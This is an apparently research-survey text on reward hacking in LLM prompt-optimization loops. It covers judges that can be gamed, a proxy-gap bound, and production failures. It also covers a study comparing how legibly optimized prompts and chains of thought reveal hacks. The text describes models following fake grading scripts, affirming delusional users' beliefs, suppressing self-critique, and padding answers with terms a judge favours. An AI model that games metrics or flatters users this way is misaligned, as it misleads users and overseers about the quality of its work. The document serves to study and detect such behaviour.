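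Reinforcement learning methods can also revise the judge during training. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) alternates between updating the judge's rubrics and training the model against them. It rewards rubrics that give a model's answers different scores, but a rubric could do that while scoring the worse answers higher, so the method also needs a ranking of the answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) rewards a new rubric partly for its similarity to one defined by people, so those people continue to influence the objective.

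## Prompts that raise the score without doing the task better

In prompt optimization, reward hacking is a change to the prompt that raises the proxy reward (the score the loop maximizes) without improving the true reward (the quality the loop's designers wanted). If the proposer happens to write a prompt that produces behavior the metric overrates, the loop will tend to keep that prompt, so reward hacking doesn't require any intention to cheat.

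### Hacking, luck and specialization

A score can rise for several reasons. New tasks and a sounder measure of quality help to tell them apart.

| Why the score rose | New tasks, same metric | New tasks, sounder measure |
|---|---|---|
| Luck, or memorized training tasks | The gain mostly disappears | The gain mostly disappears |
| Reward hacking | The gain remains | No gain, or a loss |
| Honest specialization | The gain remains | The gain remains |

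Errors in a metric are dangerous when they consistently favor something that a prompt can supply, such as length or a particular phrase. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi describes a judge that scored a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the program kept reserving memory without releasing it. A human expert scored it 1. Many other errors are harmless. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, the loop still ranks the prompts correctly, and random errors average out over enough tasks.

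Specialized rules can look like hacks because they contain specific details. Wahi's test is whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every task in the set. A limit on contract length that comes from a published standard would pass. The same limit, in the same words, would fail if the proposer had inferred it from three contracts that happened to exceed it, so a reviewer has to know where a rule came from.

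The false rule in Melcer and colleagues' logic puzzles, that every puzzle had a definite answer, is harder to classify. It wasn't a hack by this definition because it made more answers correct, but it would lower accuracy on a set with more undecidable puzzles.

### Hacking within one conversation

Two papers from 2024 showed that reward hacking can happen without any change to a model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model edit college application essays using advice and scores from a judge, which was the same model with a different prompt. The 23 original essays, written by people, went through five rounds of feedback and editing. Three hired readers with a background in the humanities then graded each version by the same rubric, without seeing the conversation.

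With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers', which fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the readers', so the gap came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as judge. The gap was clear when the writer and the judge could see the same number of earlier drafts, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The judge and the readers did agree that grammar and punctuation kept improving. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

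Alexander Pan and colleagues reported that when a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to attract more engagement, the tweets became more toxic as a side effect.

Newer models still have this weakness. *COBALT* (2026) used faulty test cases as feedback on models' code, and the latest models produced a considerable number of hacks. A hack in experiments like these affects only the conversation in which it arises, but a hack written into an optimized prompt can affect every later request that uses the prompt.

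### Failures in production loops

Wahi's paper is a field report on loops that ran in production for several months. It is useful evidence of how loops can fail, but not of how often they do. It is one practitioner's account, based on ten test sets of 9 to 100 cases each, mostly from legal and commercial document review. The pass rates come from single runs with one family of models, and outsiders can't rerun the internal systems.

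One loop optimized the prompt of a code-quality judge so that its scores would match reference scores from 1 to 5. The proposer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then wrote prose without scores. The program that read this output filled in a 3 for every missing score. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

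A constant guess can have a lower average error than a real judge. Suppose the reference scores are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives 4, 4, 3 and 5. The judge's average error is 1. Guessing 3 every time has an average error of only 0.5, even though it gives good and bad code the same score.

In another loop, a judge checked whether the executor's explanations matched those of human reviewers, but it was strongly biased toward certain standard terms. Nobody had told the proposer about this bias, yet it changed the prompt so that the executor put a fixed passage full of those terms into every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the executor was no more precise at finding defects.

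These rates probably come from very few cases, because the sets where explanations were graded this way had at most 19 cases each. In a set that small, 23.1% must be 3 of 13, but no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%. The two rates therefore seem to be based on different numbers of cases.

Wrong labels can do similar damage. One program turned reviewers' feedback into labels and marked a clause as acceptable whenever certain text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had described a violation. In one case, the executor correctly reported that an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. Because the label was wrong, the loop treated the report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The mislabeling was accidental, unlike the deliberate poisoning that Zhao and colleagues studied.

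Melcer and colleagues found little harm from wrong answers, probably because their loops mostly wrote general advice. Wahi's prompt contained specific rules, so a wrong label could lead the proposer to remove one of them.

In some early runs, executors also got perfect scores because their working files included the expected answers.

### The proxy gap

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi compares reward hacking through prompts, weights and selection, in which a program samples several answers and returns the highest-scoring one. All three change how likely the system is to produce each possible output.

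Let π be the system's behavior, meaning the probabilities of its outputs for each task. Its average proxy reward is *Ĵ*(π) and its average true reward is *J*(π). If both use the same scale, the *proxy gap* is

$$g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

The clearest sign of hacking is that *Ĵ* rises while *J* falls. A large gap between the two is not enough evidence of hacking, because it may have been there from the start.

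Wahi measures how far the new behavior π has moved from the original behavior π<sub>0</sub> by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here *x* is a task and *y* an output. The distance is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Let Δ*g* be the difference between the new proxy gap and the original one, and write *d* for the distance. If the metric's error on any single output always lies within a range of width *M*, then

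$$|\Delta g|\le M\sqrt{d/2}$$

The proof has two steps. Moving from π<sub>0</sub> to π changes the metric's average error by at most *M* times the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of *d*/2. For example, if *M* is 1 and *d* is 0.02, the average error changes by at most 0.1.

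This bound only limits how large the gap can be, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily mean a larger gap. In Wahi's counterexample, all three possible outputs are worthless and have a true reward of 0, but the metric gives the second a score of 1.

| Behavior | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Distance | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
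| B | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Behavior A is about 20 times as far from the original as behavior B, but it moves away from the overrated output. If a method can produce only the original behavior or A, its largest possible gap is 1/3, which occurs with the original. A method limited to the original or B can't move nearly as far, but its gap can reach 0.4.

### Why a small edit can have a large effect

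The bound helps only if developers can limit the distance *d*. Selecting the best of *n* answers automatically limits it to at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 0.64 for four answers. No similar formula links the number of words changed in a prompt to how much the model's behavior changes.

Swapping two output fields in the defective GSM8K seed prompt, for instance, more than tripled accuracy. The position of an instruction also mattered in one of Wahi's loops. The prompt told the executor to read a reference file, but the executor had no file tools and timed out in four cases. Adding an instruction below that one not to use file tools when they were unavailable fixed two of the cases. Putting a similar instruction at the top of the section and marking it as taking priority fixed all four.

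### No method is always the safest

If weight training can produce every behavior that prompts can, its largest possible proxy gap is at least as large as that of prompt optimization. But a search may never find the worst behavior it could produce. For instance, when Liu, Mou and colleagues tested models on simulated regulations, reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in only one of three sets.

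Wahi illustrates the same point with a calculation over five possible outputs. The original behavior has an average true reward of 0.31. A method that can shift probabilities only in limited ways represents prompt optimization, and one that can choose any probabilities represents weight training.

When the metric overrated two rare outputs, the restricted method finished with a true reward of 0.60. The flexible method's true reward peaked at about 0.67 and fell to 0.40 as optimization against the metric increased. With selection, it peaked at 0.68 and then fell toward 0.10 as the number of samples grew. When the metric instead overrated the most common output, the restricted method finished at 0.04. The restriction helped when the overrated outputs were hard to reach, but not when the original behavior already favored one. The numbers are invented, so they show what is possible, not how language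 models usually behave.

### Tightened limits and banned words

Singhal and colleagues measured a narrower behavior they call *prompt hacking*, which is adding unnecessary format restrictions to a prompt to make the checks easier to pass. They separately optimized 148 writing requests from IFEval, a test of instruction following whose rules a program can check. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts.

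One prompt changed a request for at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. Others reduced a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the original allowed. GPT-4.1 judged every prompt three times, and the majority verdict counted.

| Prompts | Flagged as hacks | Requests passed in all 20 attempts | Average length, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | not reported | 1 |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 84.5% | 14.7 |
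| PrefPO | 37.2% | 82.4% | 4.7 |
| PrefPO, minimal edits | 31% | 75.7% | 2.2 |

PrefPO has one model compare the outputs of two prompts and another rewrite the losing prompt. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that this leads to more cautious edits than scoring does. TextGrad's prompts were also about three times as long as PrefPO's, which gave the judge more restrictions to flag.

The absolute rates are hard to interpret. The judge flagged 12.8% of the original requests, including one that asked for the answer in English, and no human checked its verdicts on hacking. A 200-word answer also satisfies a 300-word limit, and a model that counts words badly may need the margin, but a prompt that asks for 200 words rules out longer answers that might have been better. Singhal and colleagues argue that such restrictions lower quality, but they measured whether answers passed the checks, not how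 good the answers were.

### Independent evaluation

The most direct remedy is to measure quality with something the loop doesn't optimize, such as human graders or a different judge. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), the same Llama 3.3 model guided the search and scored the final prompts. As a check, the researchers had judges from other model families score the saved outputs of ten prompts from their method and ten from a competing one. Their method still scored higher under every judge.

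In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ProTeGi on Swiss law exam questions with either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). Both judges then scored the resulting prompts. The table shows the gain over the original prompt on a 100-point scale, averaged over four executors.

| Judge used in optimization | Gain according to the lenient judge | Gain according to the strict judge |
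|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Strict | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The gains largely remained when a different judge did the scoring, so the prompts had not merely adapted to one judge's preferences. The strict judge's feedback led to narrower rules, such as one on which articles of the criminal code to leave out of a defamation case. Prompts optimized with the lenient judge did better on average, even when the strict judge scored them.

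The researchers also read the answers to the ten questions with the largest gains and found more detailed and legally plausible analysis. But all the improved answers were longer than before, and language-model judges often favor length. Two judges can share that bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the answers improved.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports less reward hacking in later agents produced by a loop that rewrites the software around a model. The researchers selected agents using a different signal from the one the agents optimized during their own work, then tested them on a type of programming task not used in the selection. The first agent hacked the reward in 55% of 38 test settings, compared with 39% and 32% for two later ones. The results don't identify which software changes reduced the hacking.

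### Protected test data

Testing a prompt on tasks that the proposer never sees can reveal luck and memorization, but not a hack if the same flawed metric scores those tasks. The prompt that supplied the terms the judge scored highly would probably have done well on new contracts too.

Wahi's system sets aside test cases before optimization begins, and after each round it reads only their overall pass rate. In the largest set, one round of optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 test cases. Wahi treats the similar increases as evidence that the improvement generalized, but the test gain is only two cases. Other test sets usually held four to eight cases, and the system set none aside when there were fewer than 20 cases overall.

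Protected data also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Even an overall pass rate gives the optimization loop information about that data if it affects which prompts the loop keeps. *SAGE* (2026) warns that repeated selection on one validation set can favor edits that score well on that set without improving an agent's instructions.

### Mechanical acceptance checks

Wahi's system uses ordinary code to check each proposed change before a model reviews it. The code normally rejects changes that include more than two edits or more than one new example. It also rejects changes that alter the required output format or tell the executor to read files or run commands. These checks take almost no compute. In one run, diagnosing failures, writing the change and reviewing it took about 15,000 tokens, while running the test cases took about 45 million.

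Wahi reports that the safeguards rejected or reversed 13 changes over about 50 rounds. Six of those changes had passed both the mechanical checks and the model's review, and only a new test run showed that they made results worse. One cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 include the deleted rubric, although Wahi says elsewhere that the loop selected that prompt and a human audit caught it. The safeguards may therefore have stopped fewer than 13 failures automatically.

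Code can block only the hacks that someone anticipated. The passage of favored terms, for instance, broke no format rule. Wahi plants "canary" cases with reference answers that no honest analysis would produce. A perfect score therefore triggers a search for leaked answers. A selective hack could still avoid those cases. A reviewer may also detect a hack by reading the prompt, a possibility that Biddulph and Carroll study.

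Developers can also constrain the format of the judge's output. When Wahi required a judge to write its explanation before its score, the number of code directories where it exactly matched the reference score rose from 23 to 28 of 54 (42.6% to 51.9%). But the judge had matched 25 before Wahi began revising its prompt, so the overall gain was only three directories.

### Limits on edits

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) allows at most four edits per step by default and accepts a new version only if it scores strictly higher on separate tasks. Removing the edit limit lowered scores on three benchmarks by 1.8 to 4.0 points. But on the mathematics benchmark, the paper also reports a second result with the same four-edit limit that is 4.8 points lower than the first and slightly below the score without a limit. The limit's benefit may therefore be partly chance, and these experiments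 measured task scores, not hacking.

Edit limits can slow a loop's copying of details from its training tasks into the prompt. They don't limit changes in behavior, because one edit can replace a whole section, small edits add up over many rounds, and a single sentence can make the executor use words that a judge scores highly. They can also block useful changes. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment, asking for minimal edits reduced the share of flagged prompts by about 6 points but also lowered the share of requests passed in all 20 attempts by 6.7 points. Wahi recommends tracking the total change to a prompt across rounds and, where possible, measuring how the executor's behavior changes on a separate set of tasks.

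## Whether people can read what the loop has learned

A developer who finds a rule in an optimized prompt that exploits the metric can delete it, whereas a behavior stored in weights is much harder to remove. To test the limits of this advantage, Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA and reinforcement learning the same flawed metrics and checked whether a reader could tell what each had learned.

### The argument from readability

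Biddulph explained the reasoning in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, which accompanied an early version of the study. The executor's weights stay fixed, so any strategy that GEPA learns "must be stated in the optimized system prompt" (the standing instructions that precede each request). The proposer writes in plain language, so people can read the strategy, judge it and remove it.

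Any lasting change in behavior must come from the new text, but the text can cause the change without describing it, for example through a suggestive phrase. The argument also assumes that a reader can predict what the words will make the executor do, and that deleting them will remove the behavior.

The usual alternative is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Biddulph and Carroll point out that a model may answer without writing any reasoning, or may leave out decisions simple enough to make in one step. Each chain of thought also covers only one task, so a reader can miss rare behavior. A reader who does find a hack can't remove it by deleting an instruction.

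### Three metrics with a known loophole

In *Hinted MMLU*, the executor answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Half the questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The metric rewards the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest. The researchers tested six kinds of hint separately, including a user's opinion, a black square beside one option and a fake grading script.

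In *Targeted Sycophancy*, a simulated user asks about a delusional idea, such as whether the new streetlights are there to watch them. Summaries of earlier conversations show whether the user trusts AI blindly or checks its advice. The metric rewards agreeing with trusting users, but with skeptical users it rewards qualities such as empathy, relevant facts and a more realistic explanation. The true reward applies the standard for skeptical users to everyone.

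In *Word Chain*, the executor connects two words through a chain in which each neighboring pair appears in a set phrase. For example, ROCK → ROLL → DICE uses "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". The executor must then list as many reasons as possible why its phrases might be invalid. The judge reads this criticism along with the chain, so an honest executor risks a score of zero. The true reward averages two scores, one for the chain without its commentary and one for genuine self-criticism.

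The researchers chose these three hacks because a model can carry them out without written reasoning, and they expected prompts to have the largest advantage over chains of thought in such cases.

The reinforcement learning runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same model GEPA used as its executor. GEPA ran three times with each of its three proposers, with a budget of 1,000 rollouts per run. In most experiments, the proposer saw only transcripts and scores, without text feedback.

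### How often the text revealed the hack

The study's main measure is the share of actual hacks that a reader could have known about from the text:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{hacked responses where the text states the hack}}{\text{all hacked responses}}$$

The text is the optimized prompt for GEPA and the chain of thought for reinforcement learning. GPT-5 judged whether it unambiguously mentioned the hack.

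In all three settings, among models that hacked often, GEPA's prompts stated the hack more consistently than the trained models' chains of thought did. One prompt told the executor to follow the fake grading script "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy", and the executor then hacked on 98% of the hinted questions. The highest-scoring prompt for Targeted Sycophancy described how to recognize believers and skeptics, and told the executor never to doubt a believer's idea. With this prompt, the executor's hacking rate was 92%.

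Three of the four versions of GEPA in the study included an explicit request for the proposer to look for hacks, which makes the result partly circular. The researchers also separated out the runs without this request. The table shows recall in Word Chain for prompts and trained models that hacked more than 60% of the time.

| Text | Recall |
|---|---|
| GEPA's prompts, proposer asked for hacks | 93% |
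| GEPA's prompts, no such request | 32% |
| Chains of thought after reinforcement learning | 1% |

The middle row is the most relevant to a developer who doesn't suspect a loophole, but it comes from a single run. Targeted Sycophancy also had only one such run with a hacking rate above 60%. In Hinted MMLU, where proposers found the hack easily, the request made almost no difference to recall. Most of the evidence that prompts reveal hacks nobody asked for therefore comes from Hinted MMLU.

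### People and a second judge

Two people labeled 120 of the judges' decisions without seeing the judges' answers. The judges matched the human labels 88% of the time, and the two people matched each other 93% of the time. The table shows how many of the 15 texts in each group stated the hack, according to the judge and each person. All the texts come from models that had hacked.

| Setting | Prompts: judge, person 1, person 2 | Chains of thought: judge, person 1, person 2 |
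|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 15, 15, 15 | 13, 12, 11 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 8, 11, 11 | 2, 1, 4 |
| Word Chain | 9, 8, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |

The researchers drew these samples to check the judge, so the counts don't estimate overall rates. But people found the same difference between prompts and chains of thought. The small gap in Hinted MMLU may be due to the choice of executor, because even before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B tends to mention the hint whether or not it uses the hint.

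Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge changed 4% of the verdicts on prompts and 18% of those on chains of thought. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that, for trained models that hacked in more than 80% of Targeted Sycophancy cases, this change would raise recall from 45% to about 75%. Prompts would then have a recall advantage of at most 25 percentage points over those models.

A prompt usually states the hack as an instruction. Chains of thought are harder to classify because they often describe an action without the reason for it. In one, the model noted the user's answer, decided to try to understand it, and then gave the same answer without writing that it was deferring to the user.

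### From the words to the behavior

A prompt can also contain a hack that the executor doesn't perform. Depending on the setting, 78% to 87% of the prompts the judge flagged caused hacking at least 40% of the time. Among prompts with hacking rates of 20% or less, the judge flagged 2 of 47 in Targeted Sycophancy and 2 of 39 in Word Chain, but 30 of 56 in Hinted MMLU.

Most of those 30 involved one kind of hint, a fake earlier conversation in which the assistant had already answered. The optimized prompt told the executor to repeat that answer, while the user's message told it not to anchor on its previous response. The executor only sometimes followed the optimized prompt. In one test, removing the user's instruction raised the average reward from 0.69 to 0.87. The judge had read these prompts correctly, but the text alone couldn't show which instruction the executor would follow.

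Han and Kim's experiment had the opposite problem. The prompts still contained a format rule that the executor had largely stopped following. A reader therefore needs to see some outputs as well as the prompt. In Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics test, for example, DeepSeek's shorter outputs supported the explanation that the prompt's wording suggested.

### Getting the proposer to look for hacks

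The proposers tended not to suggest reward hacking, probably because of their safety training, so Biddulph and Carroll added a paragraph to the request saying that the environment was simulated, that nobody would be harmed and that a higher score would help them repair the metric.

They also tried a *teacher*, a copy of the executor that they had trained with reinforcement learning. For each task, they showed the proposer the teacher's answer and score beside the executor's, and had it write instructions to reproduce the teacher's behavior. In a final version, they also showed it the teacher's chain of thought. The table shows how much each addition changed the final proxy reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

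| Addition | Hinted MMLU | Targeted Sycophancy | Word Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for hacks | +0.060 | +0.045 | +0.059 |
| Also show the teacher's answers | −0.015 | +0.044 | +0.177 |
| Also show the teacher's chain of thought | +0.005 | +0.036 | −0.112 |

After a correction for nine tests, only the request for hacks in Hinted MMLU and the teacher's answers in Word Chain had significant effects. The other two settings had 18 runs per comparison, while Hinted MMLU had 108, so the tests there could easily have missed a real effect.

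Because proposers tend to avoid hacks, a hack-free prompt from an ordinary GEPA run doesn't show that the metric is sound. The proposer may have avoided loopholes that a model trained later on the same metric with reinforcement learning could still find. Developers who want to test a metric this way should therefore explicitly ask the proposer for hacks.

Developers can study a model they have already trained by using the teacher to turn some of what the model learned into text. The resulting prompt contains instructions that produce similar behavior in the original model, but it doesn't necessarily describe how the trained model arrives at that behavior.

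### Editing out the hack

To test editing, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro remove the hack from each prompt and keep everything else. Gemini stood in for a human editor, who could read a single prompt in full. In one Targeted Sycophancy prompt, it deleted the signs of a trusting user and the instruction to agree with such users. The executor's remaining instructions were to respond to everyone with empathy, evidence and a recommendation to seek professional support.

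In all three settings, editing lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate, and it raised the true reward. The table gives the figures for Word Chain, with standard errors across runs.

| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Returned by GEPA | 0.392 ± 0.051 | 47.0% ± 9.9 |
| Edited, with a description of the hack | 0.492 ± 0.034 | 24.7% ± 5.8 |
| Edited, with a general definition of hacking | 0.412 ± 0.056 | 43.4% ± 9.9 |

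In the last row, the editor had to recognize the hack unaided. The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two settings, but in Word Chain the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". That looks like an ordinary style rule unless the editor knows that every user asks for criticism, so the editor has to know the task as well as the prompt.

A specific description can make an editor overlook other problems. One edited Word Chain prompt still told the executor that simple pairs such as "The car" were "acceptable and high-scoring". The task asks for set phrases whose meaning goes beyond the individual words, so this advice exploits a second weakness, a lenient judge. The exploit wouldn't show up in the true reward, because the same judge scores the chain there. A person who compared the prompt with the task would probably notice it.

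Editing also left in wording that encouraged hacking. One prompt described the executor as a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another told it to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and it then supported users' delusions with pseudoscience. In these cases hacking became less common but didn't stop.

### Shortening the prompt

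Long prompts often contain instructions that don't improve the score, which makes it harder to see which ones matter. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide each prompt into removable pieces and suggest combinations to delete. In each of 20 rounds, the model received the results of all earlier attempts and made five suggestions. The program kept the prompts with the best reward for their length.

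The table shows three of GEPA's highest-scoring prompts, each with the shortest version that kept at least 90% of its reward.

| Prompt | Original length | Shortened length | Original reward | Shortened reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU, grading script | 742 characters | 208 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 3,537 | 1,927 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Word Chain | 1,787 | 663 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

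In every setting, the researchers could cut prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the reward without making the hack harder to detect. The shortened prompt for the grading script no longer included the instruction to answer other questions correctly, presumably because the executor did that anyway. A shortened prompt therefore lists what changes the executor's behavior but doesn't fully describe that behavior.

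Deletion tests can also correct a reader's guesses by showing effects that the wording alone does not reveal. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) removed or reset one part of its optimized prompts at a time. Deleting the description of the executor's role raised the score by 0.021 on SQuADv2, a reading test, but lowered it by 0.074 on T-Eval.

Another approach is to keep prompts short during the search. *ESPO* added three components to GEPA: a diagnosis of all the errors together, several strategies for writing revisions, and a selection step that resamples the validation tasks. Together they cut the average prompt length by 47% and raised accuracy. Any one alone left the prompts as long as before or slightly longer.

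### Plain words with hidden effects

The hardest case for readability is the trivia-filled prompt that Agrawal and colleagues found by running GEPA in reverse. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder. The search rules barred prompts that contradicted the task or left out anything needed to solve it, and the original prompt contained the same placeholder without causing such a failure.

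A reader would find the trivia odd but probably wouldn't predict this failure. The trivia may not be the whole cause, because the format instruction also changed and the experiment doesn't separate the two changes. The original instruction was to give the answer "in exactly the format" shown, and the new one was to format it "exactly as" shown, which is easier to take literally. Looking at a few outputs would have exposed the problem.

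An ordinary loop doesn't reward prompts for doing harm, and shortening a prompt would remove irrelevant sentences that added nothing to its score. But if an irrelevant sentence happened to raise the score on a flawed metric, it would survive both the loop and the shortening.

Biddulph and Carroll saw a milder version in an early form of Word Chain. Some prompts told the executor never to use a weak connection and also to make every chain exactly three words long. When the executor couldn't do both, it usually used a weak connection without saying it was weak. Neither instruction describes a hack, but a careful reader could notice that they conflict.

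Other methods can produce prompts that nobody can read. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* describes "evil twins", apparently nonsensical strings that make a model respond as it would to an ordinary question. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a search for short openings to a model's response that would improve its reasoning. The openings found this way outperformed explicit reasoning instructions written by GEPA, even though only GEPA had access to correct answers. GEPA was run only once per model, and the models weren't trained to follow instructions, so the result may not apply to typical executors.

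Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unreadable prompt from GEPA. Biddulph expects that this kind of method won't produce one unless someone trains the proposer to write unreadable prompts. Methods such as RLPE train the proposer, and their reward does not favor readable text. Developers who use them should therefore check whether the prompts remain readable.

### What stays in the weights

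An optimized prompt may not mention misbehavior that the executor already shows. In the early version of Word Chain, users asked for a "ruthlessly critical eye", but the executor rarely criticized itself under any prompt. GEPA didn't need to add an instruction against criticism, so a reader would have found nothing wrong. The hack appeared in the prompts only after the researchers made the users' request more forceful. A developer who reads only the optimized prompt could miss the same problem, so the seed prompt's outputs need checking too.

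The experiments used one executor and only hacks that require no reasoning. A model usually has to plan in writing to carry out complicated hacks, such as exploits in programming tasks. For those hacks, Biddulph and Carroll expect prompts to be about as readable as chains of thought, but not necessarily more readable.

In two of the three settings, reinforcement learning also earned more reward than any prompt, so some of what it taught the model never appeared in text. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained and prompted models and using interpretability tools to describe the difference. Researchers could then add the missing strategy to the prompt and run GEPA again. Someone, presumably Biddulph, replied that they liked the idea but were unsure how it would work. The commenter also recommended repeating the search with different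 random seeds to see whether the prompts converge, since a single prompt shows only one strategy that the metric rewards.

Processing a long prompt with every request takes extra compute. To reduce this, developers could store the model's processed version of the prompt for reuse, or train the edited prompt's behavior into the weights. Training would shorten the prompt more, but developers could no longer remove a rule by deleting a sentence.

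The first commenter saw a further advantage. Training a model against a tool that inspects it can teach the model to evade the tool, whereas this loop would use the tool's findings to write a more complete prompt. This advantage holds only if the developer doesn't also use the tool to reject candidate prompts. If a loop discards every prompt that openly describes a hack, the remaining hacks will work through hints, examples and conflicting instructions.
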